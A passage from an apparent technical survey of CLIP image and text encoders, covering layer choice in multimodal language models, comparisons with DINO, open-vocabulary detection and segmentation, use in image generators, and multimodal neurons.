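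Layer 23 was the best on text and on several general tests, but layer 18 scored three points higher on CVBench. Chen and colleagues conclude that layers from the middle of the encoder are often better for counting and locating objects, and that the second-to-last layer is the best of the late ones. The second-to-last layer also beat the last layer overall with language models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. In the table above, however, the last layer did better than the second-to-last on CVBench.

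Small differences in score between layers are weak evidence that one layer is better than another. Layer 19 scored only 18.3 percent on TextVQA, while layers 18 and 20 scored 31.4 and 32.1 percent. Each layer adds its updates to the tokens it receives, so information is unlikely to vanish in one layer and return in the next. The dip probably came from an unlucky training run.

A system can also use several layers at once. Chen and colleagues joined the vectors from layers 3, 18 and 23 end to end for each patch, which lengthens the projector's input but keeps the number of visual tokens at 576. This beat layer 23 alone on nine of ten benchmarks. The score on TextVQA rose from 33.7 to 37.7 percent, and on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 35.3 to 49.2. Layers 18 and 23 together reached 46.9 on MMBench, so most of that gain came from adding layer 18.

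The last layer is weaker partly because CLIP's loss doesn't use its patch outputs, so training adjusted the layer's weights only for their effect on the class token. The patch outputs of layer 23 do affect the loss, because the class token attends to them in the last layer.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Perception Encoder has the same weakness. It combines its patch tokens into an embedding with an extra attention block, so even the last layer's patches affect its loss. Yet, as the first section described, Bolya and colleagues got much better results on documents and charts from layer 47 than from layer 50, the last. Training also updated the encoder in that comparison, but this did not close the gap. The two layers scored about the same on ordinary questions about images (76.6 and 76.5), and the last layer was slightly better for writing captions. Captioning is the task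 closest to CLIP's own training, which fits Bolya and colleagues' view that the final layers specialise in matching images with captions.

Bolya and colleagues also compared frozen layers of Perception Encoder with AIMv2, which learns by generating captions and image patches, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Intermediate layers of Perception Encoder came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial ones. The best layer varied by task, with layer 32 working best for tracking objects through a video and a layer around 40 for detecting them. An encoder trained only to match images with captions can therefore contain features for many other tasks, but a user who takes only its output will miss some of them.

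### CLIP against DINO

DINO, the self-supervised method behind DINOv2, trains an encoder to give similar outputs for different crops and alterations of the same image. Language models usually perform better with CLIP than with DINO, but the published encoders differ in amount of training as well as training task. OpenAI's CLIP processed 12.8 billion image-text pairs during training, counting repeats, while the original DINO processed 384 million images.

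Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Data or Language Supervision* by training CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same ten million images, ViT-B/16 architecture and number of passes over the data (20). Only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes on ImageNet gave almost equal accuracy, 65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO. CLIP was far better at identifying car models (74.7 against 54.1 percent) and bird species (52.3 against 43.0), where captions may supply names for small visual differences. It was slightly worse on flowers.

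They then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested the two systems on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Type of question | With CLIP | With DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| General questions | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |

CLIP's advantage was almost entirely in reading text, while DINO was slightly ahead on some tasks that depend mainly on visual detail. Two changes to the language side of CLIP's training lowered the average over all 20 sets, which was 41.4 percent. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered it to 40.8 percent, and using a large pretrained language model as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5.

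The gap is far larger between the full-sized encoders. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Bolya and colleagues measured 60.7 percent on TextVQA for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 19.3 percent for DINOv2, although DINOv2 had over three times as many parameters and supplied 1,024 tokens per image instead of 576. They used the best layer of each encoder, so the choice of layer does not explain the difference. DINOv2 was slightly ahead on POPE, which tests whether an object is present (88.6 against 87.3), and the two were equal at locating a described object. Compared with Liu and colleagues' gap of 7.5 points, this result suggests that captions account for only part of CLIP's advantage in reading text and that its training images account for much of the rest. Ten million images may also be too few to show the full effect of captions.

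Since the two kinds of encoder have different strengths, some systems use both, which roughly doubles the computation needed to encode an image. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, reduce this computation by sharing the early layers. A small trained layer converts one encoder's intermediate features into a form the other's later layers can process. In a LLaVA model, sharing 14 layers and keeping nine separate cut the extra computation from 100 to 40 percent and kept 84 percent of the benefit of a second encoder. Sharing 22 layers and keeping one separate cut it to 4.3 percent and kept 45 percent of the benefit.

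### Seventy encoders compared

The largest comparison so far is in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. It covers 70 encoder configurations, counting each image resolution separately, and pairs each with three language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. All 210 systems went through LLaVA's two training stages with a frozen encoder. These are average scores on 11 benchmarks for a few of them:

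| Encoder | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 ViT-G/16, 384 pixels | 54.3 | 54.6 | 43.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | 54.5 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Meta CLIP 2 ViT-G/14, 378 pixels | 52.6 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 49.8 | 47.8 | 40.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 36.6 |

Encoders trained with captions ranked highest with all three language models. SigLIP 2 was best with both Qwen models, and Meta CLIP 2 was best with SmolLM2. OpenAI's 2021 encoder ranked between 14th and 19th of the 70 encoders, even though it ran at only 224 pixels. With both Qwen models, OpenAI's encoder beat all three ViT-L/14 encoders from Meta's MetaCLIP and Meta CLIP 2 families at the same resolution.

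Resolution explains part of the ranking. Paired with Qwen2.5, one size of SigLIP 2 scored 51.4 at 256 pixels, 53.1 at 384 and 55.0 at 512, the highest score among all 210 systems. Its score on questions about documents rose from 17.5 to 26.2 percent over the same range, as small print became legible.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored low partly because of the layer used. The comparison took features from the second-to-last layer of CLIP-type encoders but the last layer of self-supervised ones, and Bolya and colleagues found that DINOv2's performance on text-reading tasks peaks in the middle of the network and falls sharply towards the end. Even with its best layer, though, DINOv2 was far behind CLIP on these tasks in their tests.

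The choice of language model also matters. The SigLIP 2 encoder at 512 pixels was among the best with Qwen2.5 but fell by 15 points with Qwen3, where the same architecture at 384 pixels scored 52.6. A drop this large could come from an incompatibility between the encoder and Qwen3 or from a faulty training run. Either way, a result with one language model is weak evidence about another, and the ranking of encoders might change again with larger language models.

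Training a complete system for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a test that takes less. Linear-probe accuracy, the obvious choice, predicts the complete system's scores only moderately well. The study measures the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.48 with Qwen3, 0.57 with Qwen2.5 and 0.59 with SmolLM2.

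Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla found an even weaker link among encoders trained on ImageNet's labels instead of captions. They tested each encoder in the same system, with a seven-billion-parameter language model and the same number of visual tokens. ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.4 percent for the smallest version of MaxViT, which combines convolutions with attention, to 84.9 percent for the largest, but the system's average score fell from 53.0 to 51.1. With a 30-million-parameter version of VMamba, the system averaged 59.0, although that encoder's ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 82.6 percent. VMamba scans across the image in several directions instead of using attention, and its largest advantage was in locating objects. ImageNet has one label per picture, so an encoder can do well on it without encoding where objects are.

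RAVEL, the alternative that the 70-encoder study proposes, tests whether images that are close together for the encoder have captions that are close together for the language model. It takes $n$ captioned images. For image $i$, it lists the $k$ most similar images according to the encoder and the $k$ most similar captions according to the language model, then counts how many image-caption pairs appear in both lists. With $m_i$ for this count, the score is the average share of matches:

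$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{m_1}{k} + \frac{m_2}{k} + \dots + \frac{m_n}{k}\right).$$

With $k = 100$, an image contributes 0.3 if 30 of its 100 nearest images have captions that are also among the 100 captions nearest to its own. The method compares lists of neighbours rather than vectors, so the encoder and the language model don't need a common space.

This basic form of the score, which comes from earlier work, had an average rank correlation of 0.19 with the systems' results. A few directions in which all the features vary strongly can dominate the similarities. Rescaling the features so that these directions count less raised the correlation to 0.78. Comparing images patch by patch, instead of averaging each image's patches into one vector, raised it to 0.85. The tests of these changes used the same 70 encoders, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. Its success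 still suggests that a language model benefits from an encoder that already groups images roughly as language groups their descriptions.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In 2024, Tong, Liu and colleagues argued in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that many visual errors of multimodal language models come from CLIP. They searched for pairs of images that had very similar CLIP embeddings but clearly different DINOv2 embeddings, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They then wrote questions about the differences between the paired images, such as which way an animal is facing, and collected them in a benchmark called MMVP. Each question has two possible answers, and a system gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

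Liu and colleagues later ran a similar search on their matched CLIP and DINO encoders, looking for image pairs with a similarity above 0.8 for one encoder and below 0.5 for the other. Pairs that were close only for CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written words, in different styles and settings. Pairs that were close only for DINO tended to share colours and style. Because both encoders were trained on the same images, CLIP's training captions probably caused this difference.

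The two images in a CLIP-blind pair have nearly equal final embeddings, but LLaVA uses the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer instead. Those tokens can still differ between the images, and the language model could use that difference to tell them apart. A wrong answer on MMVP can therefore mean either that the patch tokens don't capture the visual difference or that the language model did not use it.

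If CLIP were the main cause, replacing it should raise MMVP scores considerably. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested several frozen encoders with the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The model scored 31.3 percent with OpenAI's CLIP, 34.0 with AIMv2 and 37.3 with a SigLIP 2 encoder of similar size. The best encoder in the comparison, which has 1.1 billion parameters, reached 40.0. The choice of encoder clearly makes a difference, but the model still failed on most pairs, even with encoders whose failures played no part in selecting those pairs.

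### Encoder or language model?

Chen and colleagues' experiments with more training data help to separate the two causes. They trained systems on the usual 665,000 examples and on a set of one million that included additional exercises in counting and spatial relations. The encoder stayed frozen, so any improvement had to come from the projector and the language model. These are the scores on the part of CVBench that covers counts and positions in the image:

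| Layer | 665,000 examples | One million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| 18 | 41.2 | 56.3 |
| 23 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| 24 | 39.8 | 42.8 |

The standard features from layer 23 evidently already contained much of the information needed for these questions, but the model had not learned to use it. If the extra exercises had only taught the model how such questions are usually answered, its results with layer 3 should have improved as well. With the last layer, the model gained only three points, so that layer's features were probably the obstacle.

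Kim and colleagues found further evidence that the language model does part of the visual processing. They trained LLaVA models in which visual tokens could not exchange information inside the language model, though text tokens could still attend to them. With the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average of MMVP and RealWorldQA fell from 39.3 to 24.9, and the score for text and charts fell from 27.4 to 10.7. The score on questions that depend more on knowledge than on the image fell by only 2.9 points. With the seven-billion-parameter model, scores on the visual tasks fell by about four points. The larger model without the restriction also had a higher average on MMVP and RealWorldQA than the smaller one, 45.0 compared with 39.3, with the same CLIP encoder.

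They also changed the language model to process images better. Visual tokens got their own attention weights and, unlike tokens in a standard language model, could attend to later visual tokens as well as earlier ones. With these changes and features from three CLIP layers instead of one, a three-billion-parameter system outperformed the standard seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on several vision benchmarks. The extra layers supply more visual information, so the changes to the language model explain only part of the improvement.

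The encoder's output appears to be a more serious limit for documents. Bolya and colleagues discarded the last three layers of Perception Encoder, attached a three-billion-parameter language model to layer 47, and trained all the weights further on 70 million examples.

They then put both versions into the same system with a different, eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on questions about scanned documents rose from 65.4 percent with the original version to 84.4 percent with the retrained one. With a Qwen2.5 model, which was not used in the retraining, it rose from 68.8 to 83.7 percent. Part of the gain came from training on many documents and charts, but the retraining changed the encoder in a way that other language models could use.

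Errors can also arise where the encoder and the language model meet. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla tested three sizes of ViTDet, an encoder trained to detect objects. The system scored 43.7 at locating objects with the smallest encoder, 13.1 with the middle one and 35.4 with the largest. The middle encoder is unlikely to lack information about location, since it was trained for detection. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla traced such sharp drops to particular combinations of encoder, image resolution and projector, and were able to repair them.

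### Encoders in recent models, and designs without one

In April 2025, Bolya and colleagues listed the encoders of leading models whose weights anyone can download. LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 used SigLIP, Qwen2-VL used a CLIP-type encoder called DFN, and Molmo used OpenAI's CLIP. InternVL 2.5 and 3 used InternViT, which was developed for the InternVL family. All of these encoders had gone through contrastive training. In 2026, Fang and colleagues still counted CLIP and SigLIP among the most widely adopted encoders for multimodal language models.

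Fang and colleagues question whether contrastive training best prepares an encoder for this use, since a language model learns by predicting the next token. They train their encoder, GenLIP, the same way. A single transformer receives the patches of an image followed by its caption and predicts each token of the caption from the image and the preceding text. This training uses no separate text encoder and does not compare the image with other captions in a batch. After training, they discard the parts that handle text and use the rest as an image encoder.

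GenLIP averaged 61.5 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for SigLIP 2 and 53.1 for OpenAI's CLIP, when each was used as a frozen encoder of about 300 million parameters with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Its largest gains were on documents and text. GenLIP's main training run used eight billion image-text samples, a fifth as many as SigLIP 2's.

Two details weaken the case against contrastive training. Fang and colleagues took the features of CLIP and SigLIP 2 from the last layer, which is often not their best. GenLIP also had a second round of training on 39 million images with long captions, many at higher resolution. Before that round, it averaged 55.2, behind SigLIP 2, and its larger versions were behind as well. The long captions and higher resolution may therefore matter as much as the change of training task. However, GenLIP still led SigLIP 2 by about three points in a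 separate test that also trained the encoders.

Other groups remove the separate encoder. In models such as SAIL and NEO, one transformer, initialized with the weights of a trained language model, processes both image patches and text. Kim and colleagues found that the language model in LLaVA already does some of the visual processing, which makes this approach plausible. But without a pretrained CLIP encoder, the transformer has to learn what that encoder would have supplied from its own training data.

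## CLIP features in detection, segmentation and image generation

The language model in a system like LLaVA learns to use CLIP's patch tokens, so the tokens do not have to resemble words. Object detection and segmentation often compare image features with text more directly. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, while a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. If text embeddings define the classes, a user can add a class by typing its name, as in zero-shot classification. This is called open-vocabulary detection or segmentation. It requires the vector for each region or patch to match the right words, but CLIP's loss trains only one vector per image to match text.

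### Detecting objects by name

One solution is to cut regions out of the image and treat each as a separate image. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 labelled kinds of object. They trained a network to propose boxes around objects, using the 866 more common categories and holding out the 337 rare ones. Finding unfamiliar objects was not the main difficulty. With 300 proposals per image, the network's average recall on the rare categories was 48.3 percent, compared with 50.9 percent when training included them.

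CLIP then labelled each cropped region by zero-shot classification. Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On the rare categories, CLIP scored 18.9, while a conventional detector trained on labelled examples of those categories scored 12.3. Over all categories, CLIP scored 17.7 and the conventional detector scored 25.4.

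The method is also about 630 times slower than an ordinary detector, because every region needs its own pass through CLIP. CLIP also gives confident scores to badly placed boxes, perhaps because a dog is still recognizable when the box contains only half of it. Combining CLIP's score with the proposal network's estimate that the box contains an object raised the result from 13.0 to 18.9.

Gu and colleagues' method, ViLD, uses CLIP's image encoder only during training. A detector computes an embedding $r_m$ for each region in a single pass over the image, and training minimises

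$$L = L_{\text{text}} + w\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert v_m - r_m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term trains the detector to classify regions by their similarity to the text embeddings of the common categories. The second pulls $r_m$ towards $v_m$, CLIP's embedding of the cropped region, by reducing the sum of absolute differences between their entries. The weight $w$ balances the two terms. The second term needs no class labels, so the detector can also learn from objects outside the common categories. On the rare categories, the text term alone gave 10.1 AP, the image term alone 11.2, and the two together 16.1.

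OWL-ViT instead turns the image encoder into a detector. In *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) remove the step that reduces the tokens to one vector and project each output token into an embedding that can be compared with text. A small network predicts a box for each token, starting from a box centred on the token's patch. They then train both encoders further on public detection datasets. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, OWL-ViT reached 34.6 AP on LVIS and 31.2 on the rare categories, whose labels had been removed from the detection data. The small gap suggests that much of the model's vocabulary comes from CLIP's original training. ViLD's 16.1 came from a much smaller detector trained on less detection data, so the two results do not show which method is better.

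The strongest detectors still use encoders trained on image-text pairs, but add far more training. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta model that finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". The model starts from Perception Encoder for both image and text, and its image features attend to the phrase before it predicts boxes and outlines. It uses a separate token to predict whether the object is present at all, so the rest of the detector only has to locate it. The main training set has 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases.

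SAM 3 scored 53.6 AP for boxes on LVIS without training on that dataset, compared with 35.2 for OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT. On a new benchmark with a much larger vocabulary, SAM 3 reached 74 percent of estimated human performance. A smaller experiment tested the effect of training on misleading phrases for objects that are not in the image. Adding 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation between the model's predictions of whether an object was present and the truth from 0.44 to 0.68.

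### Matching patches with text

The obvious way to segment an image with CLIP, comparing each patch output from the last layer with the class names, works badly. On Pascal Context, a dataset with 59 classes, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 9.0 percent on the standard measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. If two regions of 100 pixels each share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67 percent.

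Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, trace the problem to the last attention layer. Attention gives each token three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A token's query, compared with every token's key, determines the weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In the last layer only the class token's output affects the loss, so training never teaches the patches' queries what to gather. The patches' values, however, do reach the class token. In CLIP's ResNets, where the average over all locations takes the class token's role, the final attention layer computes

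$$F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i F(v_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the value at location $i$, the weights $a_i$ add up to one, and $F$ is a linear map. Before its length is set to one, the image embedding is thus a weighted average of local vectors $F(v_i)$, and each of these can be compared with text on its own.

MaskCLIP discards the last layer's queries and keys and passes each location's value through the remaining steps. With a vision transformer, it also adds back the layer's input. These changes raised the score on Pascal Context from 9.0 to 21.7 percent without any training. The gain shows that MaskCLIP recovers a real match between patches and text, but the match is rough, since a transformer of the same size trained on the dataset's labelled pixels reached 54.5 percent.

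Before MaskCLIP, Zhou and colleagues tried the usual approach of training a segmentation network that starts from CLIP's weights. The network did well on classes with labelled pixels but poorly on others, and they suspect that changing the network and its weights broke the match between CLIP's features and text. OWL-ViT kept its performance on unlabelled categories even though training changed both encoders, perhaps because its detection data covered many more kinds of object.

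MaskCLIP can also supply training labels for a separate segmentation network. Zhou and colleagues trained such a network on Pascal VOC, with labels for 15 of the 20 object classes. The network started from ImageNet weights, and only its classifier, which consists of the text embeddings of the class names, came from CLIP. It scored 83.4 percent on the 15 labeled classes and 3.7 percent on the other five. When MaskCLIP supplied approximate labels for those five and the network then continued training on its own predictions, its score on them rose to 86.1 percent.

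Later methods restore attention in the last layer but change what it compares. *SCLIP* (2023) computes the weights as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XWW^{\top}X^{\top}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $X$ holds the tokens, $W$ is a projection and $\tau$ sets how concentrated the weights are. Both sides of the comparison use the same projection, so a patch gives high weight to itself and to patches with similar content. A patch on a horse then draws mostly on the rest of the horse.

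Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of change in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*. On Pascal VOC, ViT-B/16 scored 13.4 percent with ordinary attention and 45.3 percent when the last layer compared values with values. Replacing softmax with a function that sets low weights to exactly zero raised the score with ordinary attention to 23.3 percent but lowered the score with value comparisons to 42.5 percent. Weight spread over irrelevant patches therefore explains part of CLIP's problem, but how the layer determines which patches are related has a larger effect.

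Moon, Oh and Ro (2026), in *OV-Stitcher*, compare many of these methods on eight benchmarks. All the results below use CLIP's ViT-B/16:

| Method | Main change | Average mIoU (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 13.6 |
| MaskCLIP | Uses each patch's own value | 30.3 |
| SCLIP | Compares patches through the same projection | 38.2 |
| ProxyCLIP | Takes the relations between patches from DINO | 42.3 |
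| CorrCLIP | Also uses object outlines from SAM 2 | 48.7 |
| OV-Stitcher | Also connects separately encoded parts of a large image | 50.7 |

The last three methods no longer test CLIP alone, because DINO and SAM 2, a model for outlining objects that preceded SAM 3, largely determine which patches belong together, and CLIP mainly supplies the names. *ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) reports a still higher average, 66.0 percent, for a method built on frozen SAM 3. That average also covers eight benchmarks, at least six of which are among Moon and colleagues' eight. Unlike CLIP, which trained without outlined objects, SAM 3 learned from millions of them.

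A larger encoder can make the problem worse. In Moon and colleagues' comparison, MaskCLIP averaged 30.3 percent with ViT-B/16 but 13.9 with the larger ViT-L/14. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in TIPS, a newer encoder that learns from captions and from predicting the features of hidden patches. The largest TIPS model scored 11.4 percent on Pascal Context, while a smaller one trained to reproduce its features scored 33.5.

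The smaller model had to match its teacher's features at every patch, but the teacher's training had covered only hidden patches. To test whether this difference was the cause, Cao and colleagues trained students of the same size as their teacher. The teacher scored 6.9, while a student scored 16.0 when training hid three quarters of the patches and 31.4 when it hid none. They then added visible patches to the loss in the largest model's original training, which raised its score on ADE20K, a benchmark with 150 classes, from 3.5 to 17.6. Poor matching between patches and text therefore results largely from leaving visible patches out of the loss.

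### Text features in Stable Diffusion

Image generators use CLIP to produce images from text. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, does this in a compressed version of the image. It relies on CLIP to connect the image with the prompt, as *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) describes. At each step, the positions in the image attend to the text encoder's vectors for all the tokens of the prompt. The single text embedding that CLIP compares with images would not be enough, because different parts of the picture may need different words.

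The token vectors have a weakness similar to that of the patch tokens. CLIP's loss uses only the vector for the end-of-text marker, so nothing directly trains the vector for "cube" to describe a cube. Because tokens attend only to earlier ones, the vector for "sphere" in "a red cube and a blue sphere" can contain information about both colours, but the vector for "red" cannot contain any about the cube.

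*Magnet* (2024) examines which of these vectors give an object its colour. It takes a prompt that names a colour and replaces some of its vectors with those from the same prompt without the colour. The end-of-text marker and the padding tokens that fill the rest of the sequence significantly affected the colour in the image. The generator therefore takes some of its colour information from positions that do not belong to any particular object.

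Changing only CLIP's text features can reduce how often an image generator gives objects the wrong colours or textures. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) transforms these features before Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives them. This raised the score for correct colours from 0.38 to 0.54, and for correct textures from 0.42 to 0.57. The text features were therefore responsible for some of the mistakes, but many remained.

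### What DALL-E 2 recovers from an image embedding

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, generates pictures from CLIP image embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, call the method unCLIP because it reverses the image encoder. A network called the prior turns a caption $y$ into an image embedding $z$, and a diffusion model called the decoder turns $z$ into an image $x$:

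$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y).$$

The decoder can also receive the caption, though this helped little. The prior is needed because image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the joint space. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The distance was 7.99 with a prior and 16.55 when the decoder received a text embedding instead of an image embedding. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start reached 9.16.

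The decoder can also show what an embedding contains. Encoding a picture and then decoding its embedding several times with different noise produces variations of the picture. Properties that stay the same across the variations are probably in the embedding, while those that change are either missing from it or unused by the decoder. Variations of a surreal painting kept its style and the clock in it but changed the shapes and positions of less important details. Ramesh and colleagues also rebuilt images from only part of the embedding, starting with the directions in which embeddings vary most. A few directions were enough to show that a scene contained food, but the scene's tomatoes and bottle appeared only when the researchers added more directions.

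The decoder also made consistent kinds of error in its reconstructions. In two published examples it mixed up the colours of two objects, and in a third it did not reliably preserve their relative size. Given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP had more trouble than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI diffusion model that does not use CLIP embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the CLIP embedding does not explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object. They chose these examples for their difficulty, so the examples do not show how often such errors occur.

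The prompt "A sign that says deep learning" produced signs with garbled text. This result is weaker evidence about the image embedding, because other parts of the system could have caused the error. The text encoder receives fragments of words rather than letters, the prior predicts an embedding from the caption, and the decoder first generates the image at only 64 by 64 pixels.

An embedding can also contain more information about an image than its classification suggests. For a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" attached, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98 percent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 percent. Yet the decoder usually generated images of apples from the embedding and never an iPod, so the embedding still contained information about the apple.

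### CLIP similarity as a score

Developers also use CLIP to judge whether a generated image fits its prompt. The best-known measure, CLIPScore, takes the cosine similarity of the image and text embeddings, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by 2.5. It needs no reference image, so it can rank any number of candidates. The unCLIP prior makes a similar comparison before any image is generated. It produces two image embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding.

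Such a score inherits CLIP's errors. By this measure, the photograph of the labelled apple fits "iPod" better than "Granny Smith". If the factor $t$ was at its cap of 100, the two cosine similarities differed by only about 0.085. If swapping the colours of two cubes barely changes the embedding, it also barely changes the score.

Selecting images with CLIP and then evaluating them with CLIP also makes a system look better than it is, because the selection favours whatever CLIP overrates. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this by asking people to compare unCLIP with GLIDE. People judged unCLIP's image the better match to the caption 45.3 percent of the time, but its sets of images more diverse 70.5 percent of the time.

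### From CLIP to language models

Google's Imagen, also from 2022, already used T5, a frozen language model trained only on text. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that Imagen's developers chose T5 because it was trained on more varied and complex text than image captions contain. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes how later generators took their text features from general-purpose language models. Playground v3 uses Llama 3, while Lumina-Next and Sana use Gemma 2.

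*GRAN-TED* (December 2025) described a general trend of replacing or supplementing CLIP and T5 with language models and multimodal language models. These models are better at following instructions and at understanding how the parts of a description fit together, where CLIP-based generators often fail. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* points out that the generators also differ in their training data and methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the text encoder.

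New image generators have mostly moved towards language models for encoding text, but some still use CLIP, as do older ones. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) presents a generator with a multilingual version of CLIP's text encoder. Its developers wanted to support Chinese, and they argue that prompts are rarely long or complex and that training on image-text pairs suits the task better than training on text alone. The survey *Generative Models* (August 2026) still calls CLIP the dominant text encoder, but its examples (Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Flux) all first appeared by 2024, and the first version of Flux also uses T5.

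The uses of CLIP described above differ in which of its outputs they take and in how much training they add:

| Task | CLIP output used | What is trained on top | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with cropped regions | Image embedding of each crop | A network that proposes boxes | Slow; high scores for badly placed boxes |
| Detection with ViLD | Embeddings of crops and class names | A separate detector | Less accurate on rare objects than CLIP on crops |
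| Detection with OWL-ViT | All output tokens and the text embeddings | Box and class predictors, and both encoders | Somewhat less accurate on categories without labelled boxes |
| Segmentation with MaskCLIP | Patch values from the last attention layer | Nothing | Rough, noisy regions |
| Generation with Stable Diffusion | Text encoder's vector for every token | A diffusion model | Colours on the wrong objects |
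| Generation with unCLIP | Image embedding | A prior and a decoder | Mixed-up attributes, garbled writing |
| Scoring generated images | Similarity of image and text embeddings | Nothing | Written words can outweigh the object shown |

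## Neurons that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and written words

CLIP's image encoder responds to the meaning of words that appear in a picture, so a label reading "iPod" stuck to an apple can lead CLIP to identify the apple as an iPod. Two months after CLIP's release, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, individual neurons that respond to the same subject in a photograph, in a drawing and as a written word. They found such neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but mainly studied RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up four times. A neuron here is one of the channels in the encoder's last convolutional layer, of which RN50x4 has 2,560, and its activation is the number it outputs at each location.

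### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the encoder and look at those that activate the neuron most. Goh and colleagues did the same with pictures of English words. A third method, feature visualisation, creates an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image shows what activates the neuron strongly.

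Feature visualisation works poorly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the result mixes them or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steer it towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. Let $g$ turn an image $x$ into the activations of an earlier layer, and let $f$ turn those into the neuron's activation. A linear probe with weights $w$ learns to distinguish the earlier activations of face images from those of ordinary images. The algorithm then maximises

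$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the effect of each earlier activation on the neuron. The second term thus rewards activations that are typical of faces and also raise the neuron's own activation. For a neuron that responds to happiness, this produces a smiling face.

The best-known example is neuron 244, the "Spider-Man" neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

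The images that activate a neuron most can be misleading about how it responds to other images. For some neurons, Goh and colleagues also sampled images at evenly spaced levels of activation and labelled them without knowing the level. They labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, and more than 90 percent of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Images of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed it at least four standard deviations below zero, measured before the network sets negative values to zero. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, because they respond to a subject and, less strongly, to things people associate with it.

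### Families of neurons

Goh and colleagues sorted a selection of neurons from four models into 15 families, plus a group that respond to unrelated things. The families include people, regions, emotions, religions, brands, holidays, art styles and fictional universes. A few examples show how varied the triggers of a single neuron can be:

| Family | Neuron | Images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
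| People | Donald Trump | Photographs, caricatures, campaign hats |
| Regions | Northern Hemisphere | Bears, moose, conifers, the top third of a world map |
| Emotions | Happiness | Smiles, words such as "joy" |
| Colours | Yellow | The colour, and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
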